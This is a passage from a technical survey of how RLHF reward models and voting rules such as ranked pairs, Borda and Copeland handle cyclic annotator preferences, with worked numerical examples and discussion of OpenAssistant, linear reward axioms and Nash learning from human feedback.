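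If votes express interests, a larger majority may instead have a stronger claim. But rankings don't show how much anyone cares, so a small majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that limits how bad this can be. The model places voters and options in a common space and assumes that voters prefer closer options. The aim is to choose an option whose total distance from all voters is low.

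In this model, if a majority prefers X to Y, the total cost of X is at most three times that of Y. Let *d* be the distance between X and Y. A voter who prefers X is at least *d*/2 from Y, since otherwise Y would be closer. A voter who prefers Y is at most *d* further from X than from Y. If a share *s* of the voters prefers X, adding up these limits gives

$$\text{cost of X} \le \left(\frac{2}{s}-1\right)\times\text{cost of Y}.$$

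If a bare majority prefers one option to another, the preferred option's cost is at most 3 times the other's. This limit falls to 2.33 times with a 60 per cent majority, 1.67 with 75 per cent and 1 if everyone agrees. The limits multiply along a chain of majorities. For the annotators, A's cost is at most 2.08 times B's, and B's is at most 1.67 times C's, so A's is at most 3.46 times C's. By the same calculation, the worst case is 3.89 for choosing B and 4.85 for choosing C. Dropping the smallest majority selects A, which has the lowest of the three limits.

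These limits are rough, and the true guarantee for ranked pairs is better. The researchers who introduced the model conjectured that the ranked pairs winner's total distance from voters is never more than three times that of the best option, and proved this for up to four options. Three is the best factor that any rule without randomness can guarantee. Others later disproved the conjecture for larger numbers of options. Charikar and colleagues show that with as few as five options, no rule that picks one winner without randomness and uses only pairwise vote counts can guarantee a factor below about 3.11. The interests view thus gives ranked pairs good support for small sets of options, provided that distances fairly represent what people have at stake.

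Neither view requires one large majority to outweigh any number of slightly smaller ones. Tideman's reason for giving the larger majority this priority was the treatment of clones. That is a reason to want a rule that resists manipulation, but it doesn't show that the larger majority is more likely to be right or more important to respect.

The size of a majority may also mean little when a developer chooses the voters. Only one group opposes each of the three majorities among the 100 annotators, so the smallest majority is the one that the largest group opposes. Ranked pairs discards that majority and returns the largest group's ranking. If the developer had replaced three of the 40 people who judge by accuracy with three who judge by brevity, the groups would number 37, 38 and 25. C would then beat A by 26 votes, A would beat B by only 24, and ranked pairs would return B, C, A.

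## What a standard reward model learns from a cycle

A standard reward model fitted to the 100 annotators' comparisons gives each answer a score, and the scores rank the answers B, A, C. The developer doesn't have to choose a voting rule to get this ranking. It contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranked pairs order contradicts only one.

### When a reward can agree with every majority

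Any set of rewards would have contradicted at least one majority preference. In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues prove that when no pair is tied, a set of rewards can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, rewards that match these preferences would have to satisfy *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A), which is impossible. A longer cycle leads to the same contradiction.

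Conversely, if there is no cycle, some set of numbers agrees with every majority. The answers can always be arranged in a chain in which each one beats the next. To build the chain, we add the answers one at a time and place each new one directly in front of the first answer it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Every answer ahead of that place beats the new one, so the chain stays intact. Without a cycle, each answer also beats all the later ones, because if a later answer Y beat an earlier answer X, the chain from X down to Y and the majority for Y over X would form a cycle. Any numbers that decrease along the chain, such as 3, 2, 1, therefore agree with every majority.

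The 100 annotators' answers also form such a chain, A, B, C, but the last answer in it beats the first.

Checking every set of three answers for a cycle is enough only if there are no ties. Suppose four people rank four answers as A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1, while A ties with C and B ties with D. No three of these answers form a cycle, but the four together do, so no set of rewards can agree with all four majorities.

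### The fit to the 100 annotators

Suppose all 100 annotators compare all three pairs. A wins 65 comparisons against B and 40 against C, for a total of 105. B wins 110 in total and C wins 85. If we fix the average reward at zero, the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit these 300 comparisons are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C.

| Majority | Actual share | Share implied by the rewards | Respected |
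|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% | No |
| B over C | 75% | 58% | Yes |
| C over A | 60% | 43% | No |

The fit is poor. Equal rewards for all three answers would imply 50 per cent for every pair and an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model that predicted the three actual shares would reduce the loss to 0.628. The fitted rewards reduce it only to 0.685, about 12 per cent of that reduction.

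In effect, the fit removes the part of the preferences that runs around the cycle and scores the answers on what remains. The margins are 30 for A over B, 50 for B over C and 20 for C over A, an average of 33⅓. Subtracting that average leaves −3⅓, 16⅔ and −13⅓, which add up to zero, as reward differences around a cycle must. Dividing these remainders by 50 gives almost exactly the fitted differences of −0.07, 0.34 and −0.27.

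So in any cycle of three where every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fitted order respects a majority if its margin is above the average of the three and reverses it if the margin is below. Like ranked pairs, it keeps the largest majority and reverses the smallest, but unlike ranked pairs, it can also reverse the middle one. Here the middle majority is A's over B, and its margin of 30 is just below the average. If the margin had been 36, the fitted order would have been A, B, C.

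If the language model originally gave the three answers equally often, training with a penalty weight of τ = 1 makes it give B 38% of the time, A 35% and C 27%. With τ = 0.02, it gives B 97% of the time, although 65 of the 100 annotators prefer A to B.

### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

The win totals of 105, 110 and 85 are the answers' Borda scores, and the rewards follow their order. This is no coincidence. At the best fit, a small change to any one reward can't reduce the loss. For the Bradley–Terry model, this means that each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For A, for example,

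$$100\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+100\,\sigma(r_A-r_C)=105.$$

Now add 100 imaginary comparisons of each answer with itself, which it wins half the time. This adds 50 to both sides of each equation, and all three equations then use the same function:

$$W(t)=100\,\big[\sigma(t-r_A)+\sigma(t-r_B)+\sigma(t-r_C)\big],$$

with *W*(*r*<sub>A</sub>) = 155, *W*(*r*<sub>B</sub>) = 160 and *W*(*r*<sub>C</sub>) = 135. Since *W* always increases with *t*, an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

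Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result for RLHF. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer any score. It also allows for a small penalty on large rewards. Without one, the reward of an answer that won every comparison would grow without limit. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the equality between predicted and actual wins before Bradley and Terry did.

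The Borda order can contradict the majorities even when there is no cycle. In the earlier group of five, three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both other options, but B has a higher Borda score, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, rewards that agree with every majority exist in this case, but standard training doesn't find them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same group, with colours as the options, to criticise RLHF.

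Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose that ten of the 40 annotators who judge by accuracy claim to prefer C to B. The totals become 105 for A, 100 for B and 95 for C, so A, their favourite, takes the lead. If all 40 did the same, C, their last choice, would lead with 125.

### Annotators who judge by different standards

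The reward model sees which answer an annotator chose, but not whether that person was judging accuracy, brevity or friendliness. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. They studied it in a public dataset from Anthropic, in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half record which was more harmless. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a language model:

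| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that nobody specified. This experiment shows that merging two standards into one reward can have practical consequences, but it doesn't test for cycles and can't confirm that a large neural network follows the Borda order exactly.

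One proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer for reasons the data don't record. In one version, each answer's scores follow a normal distribution. The model predicts that a majority will prefer whichever answer has the higher mean, so it can't represent a cycle. Another version allows distributions of any shape over a fixed set of scores and can represent some cycles, just as three dice can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first.

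### Which comparisons the developer collects

The Borda score in the theorem depends on an answer's opponents, which are determined by the developer's procedure. Leaving out one pair is enough to change the winner. If the 100 annotators never compare A with C, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the other two shares exactly, and it ranks the answers A, B, C. Leaving out A against B gives B, C, A, and leaving out B against C gives C, A, B. Each time, the model fits the data perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of a cycle. Ranked pairs also leaves out one of the three majorities, but it leaves out the smallest, whereas here the omission may be an accident of data collection.

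Duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the language model produces a second copy of B, and the annotators split evenly between the copies. A now wins 65 comparisons against each copy and 40 against C, for a total of 170. Each copy of B wins 35 against A, 75 against C and 50 against the other copy, for a total of 160. C wins 110. A now leads with a fitted reward of about 0.20, compared with about 0.10 for each copy of B and −0.41 for C.

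Enough copies of the right answer can put any of the three first:

| Answers compared | Wins of A | Wins of B | Wins of C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 105 | 110 | 85 | B |
| Two copies of B | 170 | 160 each | 110 | A |
| Four copies of A | 255 each | 215 | 265 | C |

An answer benefits from copies of an opponent it beats. C needs four copies of A because it beats A by only 60 to 40 and loses heavily to B. Ranked pairs is independent of clones and puts A or one of its copies first in all three cases.

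Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few ideas with many different wordings, so the number of versions of an answer reflects the model more than what people want. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar versions. If each copy of B had half the weight of A or C, the rewards would return to 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20. The correction makes the fit robust to duplicates, but it still puts B first. It also requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and different measures can lead to different rewards.

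### How likely a cycle is among many answers

A single prompt has an enormous number of possible answers, and only one cycle among them is enough to make agreement with every majority impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. If at least three annotators rank *n* answers at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

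for two positive constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>.

The proof divides the answers into separate groups of three. Under random rankings, a group's chance of forming a cycle doesn't depend on what happens in the other groups. With three annotators it is 1 in 18, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. This guarantees at least the following probabilities:

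| Answers | Probability of at least one cycle |
|---|---|
| 9 | 16% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

The true probabilities are higher, because the proof leaves out every set of three that mixes answers from different groups. The case of four annotators requires a separate argument using groups of four answers, since four annotators' preferences can't form a three-way cycle of strict majorities.

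Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some answers are better liked than others. Each answer has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If all weights lie between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, the chance of a cycle still approaches 1 as answers are added. However, the constants now depend on the limits and on the number of annotators, *m*. Except when *m* is 4, the proof guarantees each group of three answers a probability of only

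$$\left(\frac{a^2}{6b^2}\right)^m.$$

With three annotators and weights that differ by up to a factor of two, this is 1 in 13,824. With 101 annotators, it is less than 1 in 10<sup>78</sup>, even if the weights are almost equal. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees a likely cycle only when there are more answers than anyone could generate.

Under the Luce model, the probability that someone ranks X above Y is X's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If the weights all differ, the population therefore has no cycle, and a standard reward model can represent its pairwise preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking too few people. For example, if three answers have weights of 9, 6 and 4, three annotators produce a cycle about 4 per cent of the time, but 101 annotators do so less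 than 0.1 per cent of the time.

The 100 annotators, by contrast, belong to groups with different standards, which the Luce model doesn't allow for, so their cycle doesn't come from asking too few people. The theorem therefore gives little information about how often real disagreement produces lasting cycles. It is more relevant to a developer who has a few people rank many answers, because their recorded majorities will probably contain a cycle. But that cycle may involve only answers that no developer would want the model to give.

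### When one person labels each pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), the same five researchers, Xiao, Shi and colleagues, ask why RLHF works well in practice despite results like these. They observe that in most preference datasets, at most one person labels each comparison. They prove that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest reward to a Condorcet winner if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority order if the majorities are transitive.

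With a single label per pair, every recorded share is either 100 or 0 per cent, so an answer's wins are the number of other answers it beat. A Condorcet winner has beaten all of them, so no answer can have more wins.

But if the developer asks only one annotator, chosen at random from the 100, for each pair, the "majority" in this result is that one person's preference. The three labels then produce an apparent Condorcet winner about two thirds of the time, even though the group has none. This winner is A in 26 per cent of cases, B in 26 per cent and C in 15 per cent. In the remaining 33 per cent, the labels form a cycle and the rewards are equal.

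A real Condorcet winner can also lose when each pair has only one label. In the group of five, A beats each of the others by 3 to 2, and everyone prefers B to C. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36 per cent of the time and B wins both of its 40 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues' result is correct for the recorded labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward model follows the preferences of the group those labels came from.

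It is also unclear how well the result carries over to a trained neural network, which doesn't learn each pair separately. If many prompts offer the same choice between a short answer and a detailed one, the network will learn from all of those labels together. The labels come from different people and will conflict, so the network is again fitting shares between 0 and 100 per cent, which leads to the Borda order.

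When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their votes with the majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already do this. The fitted order then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of pairwise contests they win. In the group of five, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the reward model now ranks A, the Condorcet winner, first.

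For the 100 annotators, the Copeland rule gives every answer the same reward because each has one win. Training would leave the relative frequencies of the three answers unchanged. The rule ignores the difference between a majority of 75 and one of 60, which ranked pairs uses to choose, though one might still regard equal rewards as a fair response to a cycle. The Copeland rule is also sensitive to duplicates. If a second copy of B is added, A leads with two wins because it beats both copies. Each copy of B has one and a half wins, counting the tie between them as half a win, and C has one.

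### What the reward model can tell apart

All these results treat the answers as separate options, each with its own reward. A real reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that list, so two answers with the same embedding must receive the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines how this constraint affects the fit when preferences are cyclic.

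They split the reward model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as identical. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the embedding can distinguish but no single set of rewards can reproduce. For the 100 annotators, the parts are as follows, with rewards fitted as well as possible and losses averaged over the three pairs:

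| What the embedding distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0655 | 0 | 0.0655 |
| C from the other two | 0.0580 | 0 | 0.0580 |
| All three answers | 0 | 0.0577 | 0.0577 |

If the embedding can't distinguish A from B, the model learns only that the two together beat C 57.5 per cent of the time on average, which rewards can represent perfectly. If the embedding separates all three answers, it loses no information, but the rewards can't reproduce the cycle. Separating A from B reduces the information loss by almost exactly as much as it worsens the fit of the rewards.

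Dong and colleagues measure the conflict by adding the log odds around the cycle. If rewards fit the preferences perfectly, the sum is zero. For the annotators it is 0.62 + 1.10 + 0.41, or about 2.12. The further the sum is from zero, the larger the agreement cost must be. The sum can be nonzero without a Condorcet cycle. For example, it is 0.69 for a group that prefers A to B, B to C and A to C by 2 to 1 each.

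The experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets, which contain ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and people's comparisons of answers from language models. In all of them, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embeddings became more detailed. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse.

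The decomposition alone doesn't support that conclusion. A model that can distinguish more answers can still give some of them the same reward, so its best fit to the same preferences is at least as good as a coarser model's. In the table, the excess loss falls at every step. A lowest point in the middle must have another cause, such as the way the experiments fitted the rewards, or embeddings that lost some old distinctions as they gained new ones. The evidence does support the more limited claim that richer embeddings bring diminishing returns when preferences are cyclic.

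Restricting the rewards also causes problems unrelated to cycles. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. For some groups and some sets of answers, such a model ranks Y above X even though every annotator prefers X. This can happen because the same weights apply to every comparison, and the weights that fit best overall can get a unanimous preference wrong. The Borda rule never reverses a unanimous preference when each answer has its own reward, and neither does ranked pairs.

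## Ranked pairs in a reward-model dataset

Volunteers on the OpenAssistant project used ranked pairs to prepare data for a reward model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting open dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 contributors. People wrote nearly all of the messages, including the answers that a chatbot would normally give. The project's models, which competed with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, are long out of date, but the dataset is still a useful example of using a voting rule to combine annotators' rankings for a reward model.

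### How OpenAssistant merged its rankings

In a ranking task, a volunteer read a conversation and two or more answers to its last message, then dragged the answers into order. Under the guidelines, volunteers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and not to rank answers by length or personal belief. They were to place an answer that admitted ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Despite these guidelines, Kilcher and colleagues thought preferences varied too much to rely on one person, so several people ranked each set of answers independently.

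The project merged these rankings by counting how many people put one answer above another, then going through the pairs from most votes to fewest. In the paper's example, two people rank the answers A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. A over C and B over C have three votes each, so they come before A over B, which has two. This measure of a pair's strength is called winning votes, and it gives the same order as margins when everyone ranks every answer.

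The majorities that remain form a graph without cycles. To turn it into a list, one repeatedly removes an answer that no remaining answer beats in the graph and adds it to the end of the list. Here the list is A, B, C.

The paper's appendix lists the settings in use when the paper appeared, which required three rankings and allowed at most two answers to each message. Two answers form only one pair, so ranked pairs gives the same result as a majority vote and no cycle can occur. The settings changed during the project, so some messages may have had more than two answers.

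With three complete rankings, every majority in a three-way cycle is 2–1, so the cycle can only be resolved by a tie-break, however many answers are ranked. Kilcher and colleagues don't describe a tie-break, so the outcome of a cycle may have depended on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program stored the answers.

### Cycles across prompts

Merging the rankings for each prompt separately doesn't remove a cycle from the population. Suppose that each prompt has only two answers, and that these are always two of three kinds: an accurate answer, a brief one and a friendly one. Three people rank each pair, drawn at random from a large population that is split like the 100 annotators. If a share *q* of the population prefers one kind of answer, the chance that a majority of three does is 3*q*² − 2*q*³:

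| Preference | Share of the population | Share of prompts where a majority of three agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate over brief | 65% | 72% |
| Brief over friendly | 75% | 84% |
| Friendly over accurate | 60% | 65% |

No single prompt has a cycle, but the reward model learns from all the prompts together, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If each kind of pair is equally common, the Borda order is brief, then accurate, then friendly, the same as if the developer had trained on the individual votes. Ranked pairs would put the accurate answer first if one applied it to the whole population, but it doesn't affect how the cycle is resolved when applied to two answers at a time.

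### An order without distances

For their reward model, Kilcher and colleagues replaced the last layer of a language model with a linear layer that outputs a single number. They broke each merged list into all its pairs and minimised the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over those pairs.

The merged list for the 100 annotators is A, B, C, which yields the comparisons A over B, B over C and A over C. Sixty of the annotators prefer C to A, so the third comparison contradicts the majority. The dataset doesn't mark that comparison as different from the other two, so the reward model gets the same data as it would if all 100 annotators had ranked the answers A, B, C.

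The list also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. When 65 people prefer A to B and 35 prefer B to A, the Bradley–Terry model can infer a distance from the split. In a merged list, A simply beats B, and the gap between their rewards would grow without limit unless something other than the annotators' preferences restrained it. Kilcher and colleagues sometimes added a term to the loss that kept the rewards from growing too large. Suppose this term is the average squared reward of the three answers multiplied by a number λ. The best rewards then depend heavily on λ:

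| λ | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | How many times as often the trained model gives A as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 0 | −1.35 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.86 | 0 | −2.86 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 0 | −4.67 | 107 |

(The last column assumes that the language model originally gave A and B equally often and that τ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 1.)

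The ranking is the same in every row. The gap between A and B always equals the gap between B and C, although B's majority over C was larger than A's over B.

Distances matter in RLHF because training balances the reward against that penalty. Without the penalty, the best model would always give the top answer, so the order would be enough. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model without the penalty. To do the most good overall, that model should always choose the option with the higher total utility, however small the difference.

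They do need distances earlier, when they add up different people's utilities. A strong preference then counts for more than a weak one. The total is a score, so it can't be cyclic. But people can gain influence by exaggerating. One remedy that Wojtowicz and colleagues study is to count only which option each person prefers in each choice. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it brings back pairwise votes, which can form cycles.

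OpenAssistant also fine-tuned one model only on the top-ranked conversations from its merged lists, which required no distances and no reward model.

The benefits of the reward model were uneven. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 979 on a chat rating judged by language models after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 1,068 after RLHF. Its score on a coding test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and two other scores barely changed. Kilcher and colleagues suspected this was because the reward model was trained on answers written by people but then had to score answers written by a language model. They didn't compare ranked pairs with any other way of merging rankings, so their results don't show whether it helped.

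Few developers could copy the method with the data they have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that typical RLHF datasets contain pairwise comparisons rather than complete rankings. According to Xiao and colleagues, at most one person judges each pair in most of these datasets. Every majority is then 1–0, so ranked pairs cannot sort the majorities by size.

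### One set of weights for every prompt

Later research has turned to a problem that remains even if every merged list is right. A reward model must produce all these orders with a single function. Ge and colleagues study this problem in a setting they call linear social choice. Each answer, together with its prompt, is an option *c* with a list of *d* numbers, its feature vector **x**<sub>*c*</sub>. The reward is a weighted sum of these features,

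$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_c\rangle=\theta_1x_{c,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{c,d},$$

with the same weights θ for every prompt. OpenAssistant's reward model has this form if one takes everything before its last layer as fixed. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking also comes from such a sum, with weights of the annotator's own.

Some rankings are impossible in this setting. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example of three answers with a single feature, valued 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the answers from highest value to lowest and a negative weight does the reverse, but no weight produces any of the other four rankings. If the feature is length, the medium answer can never come first. Adding features makes more rankings possible, and *d* features are enough for any ranking of *d* + 1 answers,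 barring coincidences among the feature vectors.

Ge and colleagues ask whether a rule for choosing the weights meets two conditions:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers X to Y, X has the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weights produce that ranking, the rewards follow it.

The second condition demands nothing when there is a cycle.

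Standard training violates both conditions. Ge and colleagues prove this for a broad class of losses that includes Bradley–Terry. The proof covers any convex loss that can go below its value at equal rewards, provided the loss is either strictly convex or never decreases as the rejected answer's reward rises relative to the chosen answer's.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

One annotator and three answers are enough for a reversal if there is a limit on the weights, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. With numbers filled in, their example looks like this:

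| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, which rank the answers A, C, B. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. Under this constraint, the weights with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss are about 1.00 and 0.06, which rank the answers A, B, C.

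Under the limit, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Two of the three comparisons involve A, whose first feature is far from those of B and C, so putting nearly all the weight on that feature considerably reduces the loss on those two comparisons. B and C have almost the same features, so ranking them correctly would reduce the loss very little.

A merged list, like a single annotator's ranking, has one order and no disagreement. A penalty on large rewards acts as a limit on the weights, so training can contradict a merged list even when some weights within the limit would reproduce it. In the example, scaling down the annotator's own weights to meet the limit gives the order A, C, B.

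With several annotators, the weights don't need an explicit limit. When some annotators prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large difference in reward produces a very high loss on one side's comparisons. Disagreement keeps the weights small, much as an explicit limit would.

### Rules that meet both conditions

Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that sets the weights using only which option wins each pair will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference, so replacing the votes on each pair with the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem.

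Their own rule, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it tries the remaining answers in order of pairwise wins and takes the first one that some choice of weights can rank there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule can handle cycles, but with the 100 annotators, each answer has one win, so a tie-break would have to choose between them.

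Ranked pairs can also be adapted to this setting. The adapted method would go through the majorities from largest to smallest and keep each one if some set of weights agrees with it and with all those already kept. Linear programming, a standard technique for solving linear inequalities, can check this quickly. The method would keep all unanimous preferences, because they come first and each annotator's own weights agree with all of them. If some set of weights agrees with every majority, it would keep every majority too. The method therefore meets both conditions, and the impossibility result doesn't apply to it because it uses the sizes of majorities. It still wouldn't determine the distances, since many different weights usually give the same order.

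All these guarantees depend on the assumption that each annotator's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. If the features leave out something that annotators care about, even their unanimous preferences may be impossible to satisfy together.

### More flexible rewards and more even comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether training can respect unanimous preferences while keeping the usual loss. They consider developers who judge answers by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and they treat each principle as a voter. Unanimity on a pair of answers is more likely among a few principles than among a large group of people.

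Training can reverse a unanimous preference even when the reward function is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. For polynomials of degree *d* in two features, their counterexample uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The proof rules out a guarantee against such reversals, but the two reversed answers are nearly identical, so it doesn't suggest that flexible models often make serious mistakes of this kind.

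Changing the comparisons works better, at least in theory. Subtracting one answer's features from the other's gives each comparison a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two voters have different weights, a linear reward trained on them never reverses a unanimous preference. Each voter's share of the loss then depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to the voter's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every voter's weights and so lower the loss, which means they couldn't have been the best fit.

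The one-annotator example is far from this ideal, because B and C are much closer together than the other pairs. Dividing each difference by its length before training is an easy way to make the lengths equal. Covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

This result holds whether or not the majorities form a cycle, since it concerns only unanimous preferences. Even with perfectly even data, training can violate pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure this is a fault. If a group has two camps, the condition requires the reward to switch completely from one camp's weights to the other's when a 49 per cent minority becomes a 51 per cent majority. They suggest a compromise may often be better.

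### Corrections for individual answers

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the weighted sum but let each answer have a correction of its own:

$$r(c)=\langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_c\rangle+\varepsilon_c.$$

The fitting procedure finds the smallest total correction that makes the winner of every retained majority lead by at least a small fixed amount. A solution always exists, because the corrections alone can produce any ranking. The total correction measures how badly the features fit the group's preferences.

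A new answer has no correction, so the developer can score it only with the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which also penalizes the weights for comparisons they get wrong without the corrections.

If the majorities form a cycle, some of them must be dropped. The method orders the answers by number of pairwise defeats, fewest first, and drops every majority that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers X to Y, X beats Y and everything that Y beats, so X has fewer defeats.

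However, counting defeats ignores the size of majorities. In the example with 100 annotators, each answer has one defeat, so their order is arbitrary. If the order is A, B, C, the method drops only C over A. If it is A, C, B, the method drops both C over A and B over C, the largest of the three majorities. Ranked pairs could replace this step. Like counting defeats, it never discards a unanimous preference, and here it would drop only the smallest majority.

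Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which language models wrote statements for groups of people discussing an issue. The data contain 2,710 sets of rankings, each by five people who ranked four statements. In the main tests, the researchers sampled 500 sets at a time and counted how many of the retained majorities the fitted weights reversed:

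| Number of features | Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majorities reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Corrections with penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 768 | Bradley–Terry | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% |
| 500 | Corrections with penalty | 5.1% | 16.1% | 13.3% |
| 500 | Bradley–Terry | 3.3% | 26.4% | 20.5% |

The new method reversed fewer preferences overall in every test. But in five of the eight tests with fewer features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences. A likely reason is that Bradley–Terry gives a 5–0 vote more weight than a 3–2 vote, while the new method weights them equally.

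The comparison probably favors the new method. The researchers kept every weight in both methods between −1 and 1. This limit hardly restricts the new method, which only requires leads of 0.00001, but Bradley–Terry is fitted to match the vote shares and may need larger differences. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps. They measured errors on the comparisons used for fitting, which doesn't show how well either method would rank new statements.

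### How often annotators' majorities form cycles

Nasipuri and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,710 sets of rankings contained a cycle. No one appears to have published a count of majority cycles among people who judge language models' answers. Liu and colleagues' theorems can't replace such a count, because they start from assumptions about how people's rankings arise.

Counting Condorcet cycles requires at least three people to judge every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt. OpenAssistant's published settings, with two answers to each message, would rule out cycles. The Habermas Machine data are more suitable, although the statements were meant to help groups find common ground and so may have divided people less than ordinary answers would. Four statements contain four sets of three, so the data include 10,840 sets in which a three-way cycle could occur. If people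 ranked the statements at random, about 750 of these sets would contain one.

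## Keeping the cycle: Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Ranked pairs and reward models both put the 100 annotators' answers in a single order, so both have to overrule at least one majority. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a language model directly on pairwise preferences, without trying to find an order. If these preferences form a cycle, the trained model gives several different answers, each with its own probability. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under this name, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with considering the problem first.

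### Preferences as a game

The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that can already pick the better of two answers, then training it further on people's comparisons. The probabilities don't have to be consistent with a single score for each answer, so the network can learn that 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent B to C and 60 per cent C to A. Ideally, they also don't depend on which other answers the developer collected, so adding copies of B, which changed the fitted rewards, wouldn't change them. In practice, the network still has to extrapolate to pairs unlike those in its training data.

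Researchers call a language model's probabilities for the possible answers to a prompt its policy. Suppose that two players each choose a policy, π and π′, and that each policy then produces an answer. The first player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers the first answer:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y').$$

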